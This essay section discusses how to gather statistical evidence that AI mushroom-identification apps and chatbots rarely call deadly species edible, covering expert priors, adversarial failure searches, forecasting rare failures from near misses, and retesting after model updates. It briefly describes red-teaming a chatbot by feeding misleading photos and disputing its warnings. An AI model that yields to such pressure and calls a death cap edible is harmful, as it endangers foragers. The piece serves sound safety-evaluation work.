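Kalra and Paddock's calculation treats a car as if nothing were known about it except its mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that any developer would take precautions that justify some confidence in a car before it first drives. Test miles then add to that confidence. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, similarly expect expert judgement to remain part of claims about dependability, and want engineers to state their uncertainty about that judgement formally.

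An invented example shows how much this can reduce the number of specimens needed. Suppose experts think there is a 90% chance that an app's miss rate is 0.01% and a 10% chance that it is 1%. The app then makes no errors on 300 deadly specimens. An app with the lower miss rate would do this 97% of the time, and one with the higher rate about 5% of the time, so the chance that the app has the higher rate falls from 10% to about 0.6%. This is strong reassurance from 300 specimens instead of the 2,500.

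But the result depends on the experts' starting beliefs. If they had given the two possibilities equal odds, the chance of a bad app would still be about 5% after the test. If they had assumed a bad app has a miss rate of 0.2%, which is also over the limit, the same 300 specimens would lower the chance of a bad app only from 10% to 6%, because such an app would usually pass too.

This reply therefore assumes that people have good reasons for their confidence before the test. Littlewood and Strigini insist that such confidence have a scientific basis, and note that a developer's earlier successes are weak evidence unless the new product closely resembles the old ones. There is less reason for prior confidence in photo apps, because they have often given dangerous species harmless names. A developer would have a better case for an app that gave no verdict unless the base of the stem was visible.

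### Searching for failures

Evaluators can search for rare errors deliberately by photographing death caps at the button stage, hiding the cup at the base of the stem under leaves, telling a chatbot that the mushroom is surely a parasol, or disputing each warning it gives. If the AI calls a death cap edible even once, the evaluators have proved that the failure exists, and the developer can work on it without collecting thousands of specimens.

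But searching for errors doesn't measure how often they occur. An evaluator who tries 10,000 strange pictures and finds one error may have found one that no forager would ever run into. A search that finds nothing is reassuring only if the evaluator looked in the right places. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that optimising to find rare failures can miss them because it covers the wrong kinds of input or stops too soon. For example, an evaluator who spent a month on misleading photographs of death caps might never try a dried mushroom or a question in Mixteco.

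### Extrapolating from near misses

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, propose a way to estimate the risk of failures that are too rare to appear in a test. They estimate the probability that each question will produce a bad answer, for example by asking the question many times, instead of only recording whether it did. Most questions have a tiny probability and a few have a larger one. The method uses the ten riskiest questions to predict how risky the worst question would be in a much larger set.

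The calculation transforms each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). Among the riskiest questions, this score tends to rise in a straight line as the logarithm of the number of questions rises. In practice, −ln p shrinks by about the same factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold. In an invented example, an evaluator measures the chance of an edible verdict for 1,000 photographs of deadly mushrooms:

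| Photographs | −ln p | Chance of an edible verdict for the riskiest photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 13% (forecast) |

Each step divides −ln p by 1.5. No photograph in the test had more than a 1% chance of getting a dangerous answer, but after 100,000 photographs the developer should expect to have met a photograph that has a 13% chance of getting one.

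The researchers tried the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 questions to forecast how risky the riskiest of up to 90,000 would be. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time and came within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. Some missed by much more, so the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. These forecasts are much better than none, but a developer who has to tell a rate of 1 in 50,000 from 1 in 5,000 can't rely on them alone.

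The method assumes that future questions will resemble those in the test, and the researchers did not study what happens when the questions differ. A bloom of a different species or a new group of users would break that assumption. The method also assumes that the line stays straight beyond the data, which the researchers checked only for deployments up to 1,000 times as large as the test. The line rests on only ten points, so the choice of questions can shift it. The forecast also wouldn't account for a kind of error that never appears among those ten, such as an app's error on a species missing from its list.

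Many photo apps return the same name every time they are given the same picture, so repeating the query can only give an estimated probability of 0 or 1 for any answer. To get a finer estimate, the evaluator would need the app's internal scores for edible species, which the developer would have to provide.

### When the developer updates the model

This evidence applies only to the version of the app that was tested. If the developer retrains the network, changes a chatbot's instructions or edits the table of edible species, the miss rate may change, and 2,500 clean results for the old version no longer prove anything about the new one. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to become confident it hasn't is to run the repaired program for a long time without failure.

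Suppose an app misses one of 2,500 death caps in a test, and the developer then trains it on that photograph. If the app now passes the same test, that shows only that it has learned one picture. A fair retest needs another 2,500 specimens that the developer has never seen.

Frequent updates also give a bad app more chances to pass. If a developer submits 12 versions a year, each with a miss rate exactly at the limit, and each version faces a fresh test, the chance that at least one will pass without a miss is 46%. To address this, regulators could require developers to register every test in advance and report all the results.

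Old results can keep some value after a small change. According to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, later work on self-driving cars has tried to account for changes to the car or its use. But this requires judging how similar the two versions are, and in 1993 Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity for software. A developer could at least keep a secret set of deadly specimens and run every new version on it before release. That would quickly catch a much worse version. A result with no misses could show that a version still met the limit only if the set was large and the developer had never used it to choose between versions.
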